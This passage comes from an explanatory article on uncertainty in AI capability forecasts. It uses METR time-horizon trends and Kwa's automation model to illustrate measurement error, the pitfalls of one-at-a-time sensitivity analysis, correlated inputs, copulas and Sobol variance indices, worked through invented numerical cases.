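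The noise in human times probably works in the other direction. METR found that correcting for it made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so the correction mainly lowers the newest points and makes recent growth look slower. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) argues that even errors related to task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. But METR concedes that poor estimates for long tasks could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that horizons on real work inside OpenAI are growing more slowly than benchmark trends predict. If so, the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would also be an error that grows over time.

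### Drawing the correction

A forecaster can include measurement error by sampling a correction in each draw, along with the slope and height of the line. The correction should cover only errors that several AIs share, which shift their points in the same direction and so don't show up as scatter around the line. Errors that affect one AI at random are already part of the scatter, so adding them again would count them twice.

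In the invented case, each draw would go as follows:

1. Draw the slope s and the height error e as before.
2. Draw a shared error u, in doublings, from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 95% interval is about a factor of two either way.
3. Draw the fraction of the measured horizon that is real, between 0.4 and 1 with 0.7 the most likely value, to represent the noise in human times. Convert it to doublings by taking c = −log₂(fraction).
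4. Compute the crossing date as (7 + u + c − e)/s − 12.

If the overstatement grew from nothing at the oldest model to its full size at the newest, the program should replace c with c/2 in the last step, since the middle release carries half the error, and reduce the slope by c/24. The results are:

| Chance that the line has crossed 160 hours | Within 12 months | Within 18 months | Within 24 months |
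|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements taken as exact | 6% | 73% | 98% |
| With the shared error u | 11% | 70% | 97% |
| With u, and c the same for all AIs | 4% | 49% | 91% |
| With u, and c growing with capability | 2% | 34% | 78% |

The shared error can go either way, so it spreads the dates out and nearly doubles the chance of an early crossing. The correction for human times only lowers the horizon, so it delays the crossing. The chance of crossing within 18 months depends heavily on whether that correction is the same for all AIs or grows with capability. METR's finding that it mostly affects the newest models favours growth, but by Zhao's argument the correction itself may be too large. A forecaster who can't decide between the two versions can have the program choose one at random in each draw. With even odds, the chance of crossing within 18 months is about 41%.

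## Why can changing one input at a time miss the combined effect?

The last calculation changed the slope, the height and the measurement errors together in every draw. Many forecasters use a simpler method called one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. They change one input while holding the others at their central values, record how far the crossing date moves, then reset that input and repeat with the next. This can badly understate the chance of an unusually early or late crossing, because several inputs can be off at once.

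### Two versions of the method

In the usual version, the forecaster sets each input to a low value and then to a high one, often its 10th and 90th percentiles. A bar chart shows the results, with one bar per input running from one result to the other. The longest bar goes on top, so the chart narrows downward, and people call it a tornado diagram. With ten inputs, the method takes only 21 runs of the model, one with every input at its central value and two for each input.

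In the other version, the forecaster samples one input thousands of times from its whole distribution and holds the rest fixed. Repeating this for each input gives a separate distribution of crossing dates, which gives the chance of crossing by any deadline. Each distribution reflects uncertainty in only one input, though it looks like the output of a full Monte Carlo calculation.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) separates two tasks that modellers often confuse. An uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a prediction is, while a sensitivity analysis works out which inputs cause that uncertainty. Economists often call both "sensitivity analysis". A tornado diagram is a simple sensitivity analysis, and people misuse it when they take its longest bar as the range of plausible crossing dates.

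### A case with three inputs

In the invented case, 4 doublings remain and each takes 4 months. Now suppose that both numbers are uncertain, and add a third input, the change of pace, which is the future doubling time divided by the past one. A value of 0.8 means that future doublings take 20% less time. Then

months to crossing = doublings remaining × past doubling time × change of pace

Each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, and each has a log standard deviation of 0.3. This gives each input an 80% chance of lying between 0.68 and 1.47 times its median. The inputs are also independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. (Correlated inputs would give different figures.)

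| Input | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings remaining | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Past doubling time (months) | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Change of pace | 0.68 | 1 | 1.47 |
| Months to crossing if only one input has this value | 10.9 | 16 | 23.5 |

The tornado diagram for this case has three identical bars, each running from 10.9 to 23.5 months. Suppose a company needs 9 months to prepare. The chance of crossing the threshold within that time is 2.8% when only one input is sampled, but 13% when all three are. A company looking only at the diagram might conclude that it has enough time, because none of the bars reaches 9 months.

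Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent inputs add. Each input has a log standard deviation of 0.3, so three inputs together have a variance of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 and a log standard deviation of 0.52. The natural logarithm of 16/9 is 0.575, so 9 months is 1.92 standard deviations below the 16-month median when one input varies and 1.11 when all three do.

| Inputs sampled | 80% interval (months) | Chance of crossing within 9 months | Chance of crossing within 24 months |
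|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 exactly | 0% | 100% |
| One | 10.9 to 23.5 | 2.8% | 91% |
| Two | 9.3 to 27.6 | 8.8% | 83% |
| All three | 8.2 to 31.1 | 13% | 78% |

The relative error is largest for the earliest deadlines. Sampling one input gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of crossing the threshold within 6 months, while sampling all three gives 3%, more than fifty times as much. For deadlines after the median, sampling one input overstates the chance. A business planning to use the new capability in two years would think it had a 91% chance of having it by then, when sampling all three gives 78%.

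Setting all three inputs to their 10th percentiles at once gives about 5 months, which is too early to be the 10th percentile of the crossing time. All three inputs are that low in only one draw in a thousand. Other combinations also give a crossing within 5 months, but the total chance is still only 1.3%. The true 10th percentile is 8.2 months, between this result and the 10.9 months from the one-at-a-time bars.

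### Why the combined chance is larger

Most early crossings happen without any extreme input. For example, a draw might have 3.3 doublings remaining, a past doubling time of 3.3 months and a change of pace of 0.82. Each input has about a one in four chance of being at least that low. Lowering only one of them to that value gives a crossing at about 13 months, but lowering all three gives 3.3 × 3.3 × 0.82 = 8.9 months.

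The spread grows when all the inputs vary at once, even though they don't interact on the logarithmic scale. An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only when two or more inputs change together. Here, an 18% shorter doubling time lowers the logarithm of the crossing date by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. The spread grows because more inputs contribute to it. It grows by a factor of √3 rather than 3 because in many draws a low value of one input partly cancels a high value of another.

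The deadline then introduces an interaction, because whether the crossing comes within 9 months is a yes-or-no question. In the draw above, changing any one input from its median leaves the answer at no, and so does changing any two, which gives about 10.9 months. The answer becomes yes only when all three change, so the whole effect is an interaction. This is why the single-input chances can't be added up. They are about 2.8% each and sum to 8.3%, which misses more than a third of the 13%.

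Even without a deadline, the inputs interact in their effect on the crossing date, because the model multiplies them. The first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues changes one input at a time, starting from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI reaches a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon adds only 0.6. They correctly conclude that the doubling time matters far more. But making both changes adds 6.0 years, more than the 5.4 years from summing the separate effects, because halving the horizon requires an extra doubling, which now takes twice as long.

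### Putting the bars back together

A forecaster can recover the combined interval from one-at-a-time results if the inputs are independent and their effects add up. In the three-input case, the effects add on the logarithmic scale, where each bar extends 0.384 above and below the median. The square root of the sum of the three squared distances is 0.666, which corresponds to a factor of 1.95. Dividing and multiplying 16 months by this factor gives 8.2 and 31.1 months, the same interval as sampling all three inputs together.

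Combining the bars the same way in months gives only a rough answer. Each bar extends 5.1 months below the median and 7.5 above it, so the combined interval runs from 7.2 to 29.0 months. Adding the distances without squaring them is much worse, since it puts the early end at 0.7 months.

The logarithmic version is exact only because the inputs are lognormal. For other independent inputs whose effects add, the variances still add, but the percentiles depend on the shapes of the distributions. Some models aren't additive on any convenient scale. For example, if the forecaster adds an uncertain delay for confirming that an AI has crossed the threshold, the formula becomes a product plus another term, so the effects don't add in either months or log months. It's then easier to sample all the inputs together, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for a formula this simple.

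### The ball inside the cube

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument, which it calls "possibly definitive", against changing one input at a time. If three inputs each have their own axis, with each range scaled to a length of 1, every combination of inputs is a point in a cube, with the central case in the middle. A one-at-a-time analysis starts from the middle and moves half a unit along one axis, so it ends at the centre of a face. It never reaches the corners, where all three inputs are extreme together.

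All the tested points therefore lie in the ball that just fits inside the cube. The ball fills π/6 of the cube, or about 52%, and leaves 48% outside. With k inputs, the share of the cube inside the ball is

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This share shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows.

| Number of inputs | Share of the cube outside the ball |
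|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 8 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 99.75% |

The ball overstates what the method covers, because the tested points lie only on lines through the middle of the cube. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the ball "a very generous upper bound" on their coverage. If the forecaster also counts all the points between the tested ones as covered, the covered region with three inputs is an octahedron that takes up one sixth of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent shape takes up less than one part in three million.

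The percentages make the argument look stronger than it is, because a share of the cube's volume is a probability only if the inputs are independent and every value in each range is equally likely. Lognormal inputs cluster around their medians, which seems to favour changing one input at a time, but they can also fall outside any finite range. With three inputs, a ball that reaches the 10th and 90th percentiles on the logarithmic axes contains only 35% of the draws. With ten, it contains 0.2%.

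Monte Carlo sampling is better because its points land throughout the space, in proportion to how likely each region is. Volume alone can't explain the advantage, since ten thousand separate points have no volume.

The geometry also doesn't show how the model behaves outside the ball. In the three-input case nothing surprising happens there. A forecaster who knows that the model multiplies its inputs can calculate the 5-month corner from the three bars without testing it, but can't learn from the bars alone that the model multiplies them. So the argument shows that a one-at-a-time analysis can't detect interactions, but it doesn't show that there are any. Saltelli and colleagues accept this limit, since they call the method perfunctory unless the modeller has shown that the model is linear.

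Some models behave very differently away from the centre. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a summary by Saltelli, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which a one-at-a-time analysis would never find. A quick partial test is to run the model at one or two corners and compare the results with those predicted from the bars. A mismatch proves that the inputs interact on the chosen scale. A match is weaker evidence that they don't, since they might interact at points that weren't tested.

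### What the method is still good for

One-at-a-time analysis remains popular. The published version of Saltelli and colleagues' review examined 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. Some reasons for the method's popularity are good. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that if the result changes when only one input changes, that input must be the cause, at least at that starting point. The analysis also begins from values at which the model is known to work, so the model is less likely to crash.

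Crashes can be useful, though. Saltelli and colleagues say that modellers usually find errors in the model when they run a global analysis, which moves the inputs together. They also give a less respectable reason for avoiding it, taken from the economist Edward Leamer, which is that an honest calculation may produce such a wide range of results that the client doesn't want to see it.

A forecaster can test more combinations of input values by repeating the one-at-a-time analysis from many starting points, while still attributing each change in the result to a single input. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) describes one such method, which Morris introduced in 1991. The forecaster picks several starting points, changes one input at a time by a fixed step from each point, and divides the change in the result by the step. Inputs with small effects at every starting point are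 unimportant, and the forecaster can drop them from further analysis.

In the three-input case, adding one month to the past doubling time delays the crossing by 4 months if the other two inputs are at their medians, 1.9 months if both are at their 10th percentiles, and 8.6 months if both are at their 90th. Testing from only one starting point would miss this interaction. Finding how much of the total uncertainty each input causes requires a further calculation that splits up the variance of the result.

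### METR's 2025 extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues published a chart of the sampling type with their forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon. For each row, they randomly altered their data 10,000 times and recorded the crossing dates. In separate rows, they resampled the tasks, the AIs' attempts at them, and the models. In another, they tried ten combinations of settings for the fitting program, such as whether to give tasks from large families less weight. In one more, they multiplied every task's length by a random factor taken from the observed spread in human times. A box marks the middle half of the dates in each row, and lines extend to the 10th and 90th percentiles.

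Besides showing each source in its own row, they combined the sources into an overall estimate for the long-run trend and another for the 2024–2025 trend, according to the first version of the paper. The forecast therefore avoids the mistake in the three-input case, at least for the sources in the chart. Their 80% interval is about two years wide, and the first version attributes most of that width to the limited set of tasks and to variation between runs.

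But no row varies the future pace, which Kwa and colleagues count among the main sources of their uncertainty. This is like keeping the change of pace at 1 in every draw of the three-input case, so combining the rows still leaves out uncertainty about the future pace.

The 2025 paper's central estimate of mid-2029 is about 4.3 years after its publication, and the 80% interval extends about a year to either side, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.18. In a rough calculation, adding an independent change of pace with a log standard deviation of 0.3, the made-up value from above, raises the total to 0.35. The 80% interval then runs from about the end of 2027 to the end of 2031, twice as wide as before. The pace does seem to have changed, since the recent trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is much faster than the long-run trend in the 2025 paper.

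METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that announced the paper, tests two larger errors separately. A factor-of-10 error in the measured horizons moves the arrival date by around 2 years, and fitting the trend only to 2024 and 2025 data brings the date forward by about 2.5 years. If the horizons are ten times too high and the faster trend also continues, adding the two effects suggests an arrival about half a year earlier than the original forecast.

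Changing one input at a time can miss the combined effect because the delay caused by a measurement error depends on the pace of progress. A factor-of-10 error is 3.3 doublings, which take 1.9 years at the long-run pace but only 1.3 years at the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models.

### Kwa's model of AI research automation

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, lead author on the time-horizon paper, published an 8-parameter model that forecasts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* presents it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters.

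Kwa wrote it partly because of a one-at-a-time result. In the larger model, changing only the parameter that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can pin that parameter down, so he left time horizons out. Changing one input at a time works well here, because an input that can move the forecast by 21 years is a problem whatever values the others take.

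His model has two equations:

rate of increase of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and E is the value of C × S at which AI automates half the tasks. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f reaches 0.9, there are ten times as many people for each remaining task. This speeds up research, which raises S and automates more tasks.

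Kwa describes his ranges for the inputs as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. These are the main ones:

| Input | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | How slowly better AI turns into more automation |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | How quickly software improvements get harder to find |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Fraction of tasks already automated |
| α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Weight of labour relative to computing power |
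| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Combined returns to labour and computing power |

He draws the inputs independently from triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one and then falls in a straight line to the highest. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. (He gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.)

His sensitivity plot shows how the median date changes with each input, and only two inputs, β and 1/v, matter much. In the first equation, a tenfold gain in software efficiency halves the growth rate that a given amount of research produces if β is 0.3, and cuts it to a tenth if β is 1. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in C × S if 1/v is 1.5, and a more than 200-million-fold increase if it is 4.2.

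Kwa reports that 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to push the date into 2036, and that setting β to 0.9 moves it only to 2034. He concludes that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation and steep diminishing returns. A tornado diagram can't show this combined effect because it changes one input at a time.

His plot fixes one input at a time and samples the others, which improves on a pure one-at-a-time analysis. But it shows only medians, which can hide the same combined effect. In the three-input case, fixing one input at its 10th percentile and sampling the other two gives a median of 10.9 months, the same as the end of the bar, yet 33% of those draws cross within 9 months.

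If the median date is 2034 when β is 0.9, half of the simulations with that β reach 99% automation after 2034, some of them probably after 2036. Kwa's range for 1/v includes 3.6, so slow automation alone can bring the median to 2036, and "both" is a little too strong.

If both triangular distributions peak midway between their ends, 1/v exceeds 3.6 in about 10% of draws, β exceeds 0.9 in about 4%, and both happen in only 0.4%. The chance of a date after 2036 must be higher than 0.4%, since moderately high values of both inputs can combine with values of the other inputs that slow progress. Kwa could estimate this chance by counting the simulations that give a date after 2036.

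That count would still leave out the case that worries him most. He writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. In his example of a wall, growth in computing power and labour slows around 2030 and there are no new breakthroughs. But he gives a single path for each. Labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. A forecaster who thinks an earlier slowdown is plausible would have to draw those paths at random too.

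## What happens when the inputs are correlated?

A forecaster who draws future paths of labour and computing power at random for Kwa's model has to decide whether to draw them independently. The same investors pay for researchers and computers, so if spending stalls, both will probably slow down. Independent draws will produce too few futures in which both slow, and too many in which one stalls while the other grows quickly.

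Inputs like these are correlated, meaning that learning one changes what a forecaster should believe about the other. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two inputs move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in step). Multiplying it by the two standard deviations gives the covariance. Correlation changes which combinations of inputs are likely without changing the range of each one, so it can make an early crossing much more or less probable even if the median stays the same.

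### Where correlation comes from

Two parameters fitted to the same data are usually correlated. For example, the slope of the line fitted to the nine models is correlated with the line's level at the last release.

The inputs are also correlated because METR tests all the AIs on the same tasks, so their measurements share errors. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between different AIs' success on the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian account for this in their statistical model by giving each task a single difficulty that applies to every AI.

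Suppose each of the nine horizons in the invented case is typically off by half a doubling. If all nine share the same error, the whole line moves up or down, and the crossing date is typically off by 2 months whatever the threshold. If the nine errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the line moves up or down less, but they also tilt it. The crossing date is then typically off by 2.5 months for a threshold of 160 hours and by 6 months for one of 250,000 hours.

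Real errors may fall somewhere between these two cases. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025), a summary of his work at the UK AI Security Institute, reports unexplained blocks in the correlations between models in METR's data. If the newest models formed such a block and shared an error, it would lift one end of the line and tilt it.

A common cause can also link inputs unrelated to measurement. Kwa and colleagues expect that growth in computing power, training AIs to act as agents, and AI doing AI research could all change the trend. A shortage of computing power would lengthen the doubling time and might also reduce the number of model releases, leaving fewer chances for a single model to beat the trend line.

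Finally, a forecaster's general outlook can affect all of their estimates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates how long AI will take to get from doing well on a benchmark of machine-learning engineering to coding far faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. It divides this progress into seven gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch each estimated the size of every gap. Jurkovic's median is at or below Lifland's on all seven, while FutureSearch's is above Lifland's on six. At the 2024 pace of progress, the medians add up to 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch.

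Three sets of estimates are too few to measure a correlation, and the pattern may come partly from differences in the forecasters' evidence rather than their temperament. The pattern still affects how a program should combine the estimates. If the program picks one forecaster at random for each draw and uses all seven of that forecaster's medians, the totals keep their full spread. If it picks a forecaster separately for each gap, only one draw in 2,187 uses Jurkovic's whole list, and the totals cluster near the middle.

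### Slope and level in the fitted line

The nine-model line has a slope of 0.25 doublings a month, with a standard error of 0.026, and a level of 10 hours at the last release, with a standard error of 0.37 doublings. The correlation between the two errors is 0.84. An approximate formula shows what this does to the crossing date:

variance of the date ≈ A² × variance of slope + B² × variance of level + 2 × A × B × covariance

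A is the number of months the crossing date moves when the slope rises by one unit, and B is the number of months it moves when the level rises by one unit. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) gives the general version for any number of fitted parameters.

Raising the level by one doubling brings the crossing forward by 4 months, so B is −4. Raising the slope by 0.01 brings it forward by about 0.64 months, so A is −64. The slope term is then 2.7, the level term 2.2 and the covariance term 4.1. They add up to 9.0, so the standard deviation is √9.0 = 3.0 months. A program that draws the slope and the level independently gives a standard deviation of only 2.2 months, because it omits the covariance term.

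Leaving out the covariance can also make the forecast far too wide. Regression software usually reports a slope and an intercept, which is the height of the line at the date the software counts as zero. Suppose that date is 100 months before the middle release. A steeper line through the same nine models must be lower at that date, so the correlation between slope and intercept is now −0.997. The slope and intercept terms of the variance add up to 282 and the covariance term is −273, so the total is still 9 and the standard deviation is about 3 months. Without the covariance term, the standard deviation would be about 17 months.

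| What the program draws independently | Standard deviation of the crossing date | Chance that the line crosses within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and height at the middle release | 3.0 months | 6% |
| Slope and level at the last release | 2.2 months | 2% |
| Slope and height 100 months before the middle | 17 months | 40% |

Only the top row is right, because the slope and the height at the middle release really are independent. In the bottom row, 15% of draws also cross the threshold before the last release, although the fitted line had reached only 10 hours by then.

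Leaving out the covariance can make the forecast too narrow or too wide, depending on the covariance's sign. When the forecaster uses the level at the last release, a slope that is too steep tends to come with a level that is too high. Both errors make the predicted crossing too early, so ignoring the covariance makes the forecast too narrow. With the distant intercept, a slope that is too steep comes with a starting point that is too low. These errors nearly cancel, and the forecast is too wide if the covariance is ignored. If the forecaster includes the covariance, all three ways of describing the line give the same answer.

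Large models can depend on this cancellation even more. Gutenkunst and colleagues studied models of living cells, including one with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points, and found that parameters fitted together can each be very uncertain while the model's predictions remain precise, because the errors compensate for one another. Measuring each parameter separately gives uncorrelated errors and, unless the measurements are very precise, much vaguer predictions. They also warn that the variance formula can be inaccurate when a model is strongly curved. In one of their examples, it gave a much larger uncertainty than Monte Carlo sampling did. The invented line is nearly straight over the relevant range, so the formula's 3.0 months agrees well with the simulated 80% interval of 12.6 to 20.4 months.

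### Correlation in the three-input case

The previous section multiplied three independent inputs: doublings remaining, past doubling time and change of pace. Each had a log standard deviation of 0.3, and the chance of crossing within 9 months was 13%. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of ρ on the log scale, the variance of the logarithm of the time until crossing is 0.27 × (1 + 2ρ).

| Correlation between each pair | Median (months) | 80% interval (months) | Chance within 9 months | Chance within 24 months |
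|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 16 | 10.5 to 24.4 | 4% | 89% |
| 0 | 16 | 8.2 to 31.1 | 13% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 6.2 to 41.0 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 | 16 | 5.0 to 50.7 | 26% | 67% |

The median is 16 months in every row because the three logarithms are jointly normal, so the median of their sum does not depend on the correlation. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the median and on the range of every input, yet one could give a 4% chance of crossing within 9 months and the other 22%. A company that needs 9 months to prepare would want to know which correlation each forecaster assumed.

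In the bottom row, all three inputs reach their 10th percentiles together, so the 10th percentile of the crossing time is 5 months. Under independence, 5 months was too early to be the 10th percentile. The lowest correlation that all three pairs of inputs can share is −0.5, where their variations cancel completely and every draw crosses at 16 months.

Inputs can plausibly be correlated positively or negatively. If the forecaster takes the current level and the past doubling time from the same fitted line, a shorter doubling time usually comes with a higher level, and so with fewer doublings remaining. The past doubling time and the number of doublings remaining are then positively correlated. The past doubling time and the change of pace can be negatively correlated, because the change of pace is the future doubling time divided by the past one. If chance makes the past estimate too short,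 the ratio has to be larger to give the true future doubling time.

### How to draw correlated inputs

When the inputs come from a fit, the forecaster can draw them together from that fit. In a bootstrap, this means keeping the slope and the level from the same refit. In a Bayesian analysis, it means drawing from the joint posterior, the probability distribution over all the unknown quantities given the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses METR's measurements to estimate the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI and the shape of the trend in one model, then computes a crossing date from each posterior draw. The draws include only the dependence that the model represents. The analysis treats the human times as exact, so it leaves out an error that affects every AI, and its author warns that the intervals are too narrow.

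When the correlation comes from a known cause, the program can draw the cause first. To get a correlation of 0.5 in the three-input case, it draws one standard normal number z for the shared cause and another, e, for each input. It then sets

log of input = log of median + 0.3 × (0.707 × z + 0.707 × e)

Half of each input's variance then comes from the shared cause. A forecaster could replace z with something concrete, such as the growth of spending on AI, and argue about its range directly. But one shared cause can't make all three pairs negatively correlated. To model that, the forecaster can draw the three logarithms from a multivariate normal distribution. Statistical software can do this given the medians, standard deviations and pairwise correlations.

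A copula is a function that specifies how the percentiles of several inputs move together. It is useful when the inputs have different kinds of distributions, because Sklar's theorem guarantees that a forecaster can choose each input's own distribution (its marginal distribution) separately from the copula. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas for estimating how AI failures spread through the stages of a business process.

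*Uncertainty Propagation in a Multiscale CALPHAD-Reinforced Elastochemical Phase-field Model* (2019), a materials-science paper, uses the most common type, the Gaussian copula. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the steps are:

1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, x and e. Suppose they are −0.8 and −0.5.
2. Compute y = 0.5 × x + √(1 − 0.5²) × e, which here is −0.83. The numbers x and y now have the right correlation.
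3. Convert x and y to percentiles of the standard normal distribution. They are at about the 21st and the 20th.
4. Read off the value at that percentile of each input's own distribution.

Suppose that x is the number of doublings remaining, with the same lognormal distribution as before, and y is a multiplier on the past doubling time, with a triangular distribution from 0.5 to 2 that peaks at 1. The 21st percentile of x is 3.1 doublings, and the 20th percentile of y is 0.89. If the past doubling time is 4 months, AI crosses the threshold in this draw after about 3.1 × 0.89 × 4 = 11 months.

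A single correlation coefficient doesn't determine how often inputs take extreme values together. Under the Gaussian copula above, if one input is in its lowest 1%, the other is also in its lowest 1% about 13% of the time. The Clayton copula, another of the types Perrier lists, ties low values together more tightly. With the same rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the values), it raises that 13% to about 50%. The two copulas are hard to tell apart in ordinary draws, but they give quite different chances of a very early crossing. A Clayton-like pattern could arise if a breakthrough in AI research would shorten every input at once, while slow progress in one input was only weakly related to slow progress in the others.

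### When nobody knows the correlation

Even with data, the form of the dependence between inputs is hard to identify. *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence* (2018) tests this on the properties of a composite material. The inputs were strongly dependent by construction, and a small sample made that clear but couldn't show which copula was right. *Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs* (2026) points out that marginal distributions and correlations don't fully determine the dependence, so a forecaster who has only these is still making a modelling choice.

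Forecasters of AI thresholds often have no sample from which to estimate a correlation, because their inputs are judgements. They can instead ask themselves, for example, whether they would change their range for the threshold if someone convinced them that the doubling time was 3 months. If they would, the two inputs are correlated, and the size of the change is a rough guide to the correlation coefficient.

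Many modellers assume independence. *Parametric probabilistic approach for cumulative fatigue damage using double linear damage rule* (2024), a study of metal fatigue, does so because information about covariances is hard to obtain. One good argument for assuming independence is that the forecaster doesn't have to invent numbers that nobody can check. Another is that in the three-input case the assumption doesn't affect the median. Central estimates from real data can also be right when the assumption is false. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption behind METR's logistic fit "certainly wrong" but add that the fitted success curves may still be right. A forecaster who considers correlations of −0.3, 0 and 0.5 equally likely gets an average chance of 13% for the 9-month deadline, the same as under independence.

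That last argument works only if the forecaster has no idea of the correlation's sign, and usually they have some idea. A shared outlook or a common cause such as spending tends to push the crossing date the same way through every input, which makes both early and late crossings more likely. Assuming independence also means assuming that the correlation is exactly zero. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, remarks that this assumption rarely gets scrutiny. In his example, a model for making decisions under risk, ignoring or simplifying the dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

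Iskandar's method avoids choosing a correlation. It divides each input's distribution into slices, considers every way of spreading probability over the combinations of slices that preserves each input's own distribution, and reports the lowest and highest chances that result. In the three-input case, the chance of a crossing within 9 months could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 60%. The top of that range requires a contrived pattern in which very low values of one input always come with middling values of the others. That pattern also moves the median below 9 months. Bounds this wide are of little help to a company in planning.

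It is more useful to report the result under a few correlations that the forecaster can defend, as in the table for the three-input case. A forecaster who wants a single number can treat the correlation as another uncertain input and draw a new value in each simulation run. If the correlation is probably positive and the forecaster treats all values from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely, the chance of crossing within 9 months is 18%.

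## Which uncertain inputs matter most when all of them vary together?

Global sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a forecast among its inputs while all of them vary. This can help a forecaster who has time to study only one input choose the one that would narrow the forecast most. Sampling all the inputs together, with their correlations, gives the chance of crossing a threshold by a deadline, but it doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A tornado diagram can mislead here because it moves one input at a time.

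### Dividing up the variance

The usual method measures uncertainty by the variance of the result. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) shows that when the inputs are independent, this variance splits exactly into one part for each input, one for the interaction between each pair of inputs, and so on up to the interaction of all the inputs. Dividing each part by the total variance gives the Sobol indices, which add up to 1.

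The first-order index of an input x, for a result Y, is

S = Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | x] is the average result when x has a known value and the other inputs still vary. S is therefore the share of the variance that learning x would remove, on average. The total index adds every interaction that involves x:

T = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except x]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned every input except x. Most analysts calculate only these two indices for each input, because the full list of parts gets long. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to software for these calculations, count 1,023 parts for a model with ten inputs.

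In the three-input case, doublings remaining, past doubling time and change of pace are independent, and each contributes 0.09 of the 0.27 variance in the logarithm of the crossing time. Learning the value of any one input therefore removes one third of that variance. Each input's total index is also one third, because the inputs don't interact on the logarithmic scale.

The shares change if the question is whether AI will cross the threshold within 9 months. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and the chance of yes is p = 0.134, the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.134 × 0.866 = 0.116. Each input has a first-order index of about 16%, so their separate effects add up to 49% of the variance. Interactions between pairs account for another 22%, and the interaction of all three for 29%. Each input's total index is 60%.

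For example, learning that the past doubling time was 2.7 months, its 10th percentile, raises the chance of crossing within 9 months from 13% to 33%. Learning that it was 4 months lowers the chance to 9%, and 5.9 months lowers it to about 1%. A 33% chance is less certain than a 13% chance, so learning an input can increase the variance. The index averages over all the values the input might have.

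### The answer depends on the question

The same three inputs have different indices for different questions.

| Result of interest | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input | Share from interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the crossing time | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Crossing time in months | 30% | 36% | 9% |
| Crossed within 16 months? | 22% | 54% | 35% |
| Crossed within 9 months? | 16% | 60% | 51% |
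| Crossed within 6 months? | 9% | 71% | 73% |

An earlier deadline leaves more to interactions because a very early crossing usually needs several inputs to be low at once.

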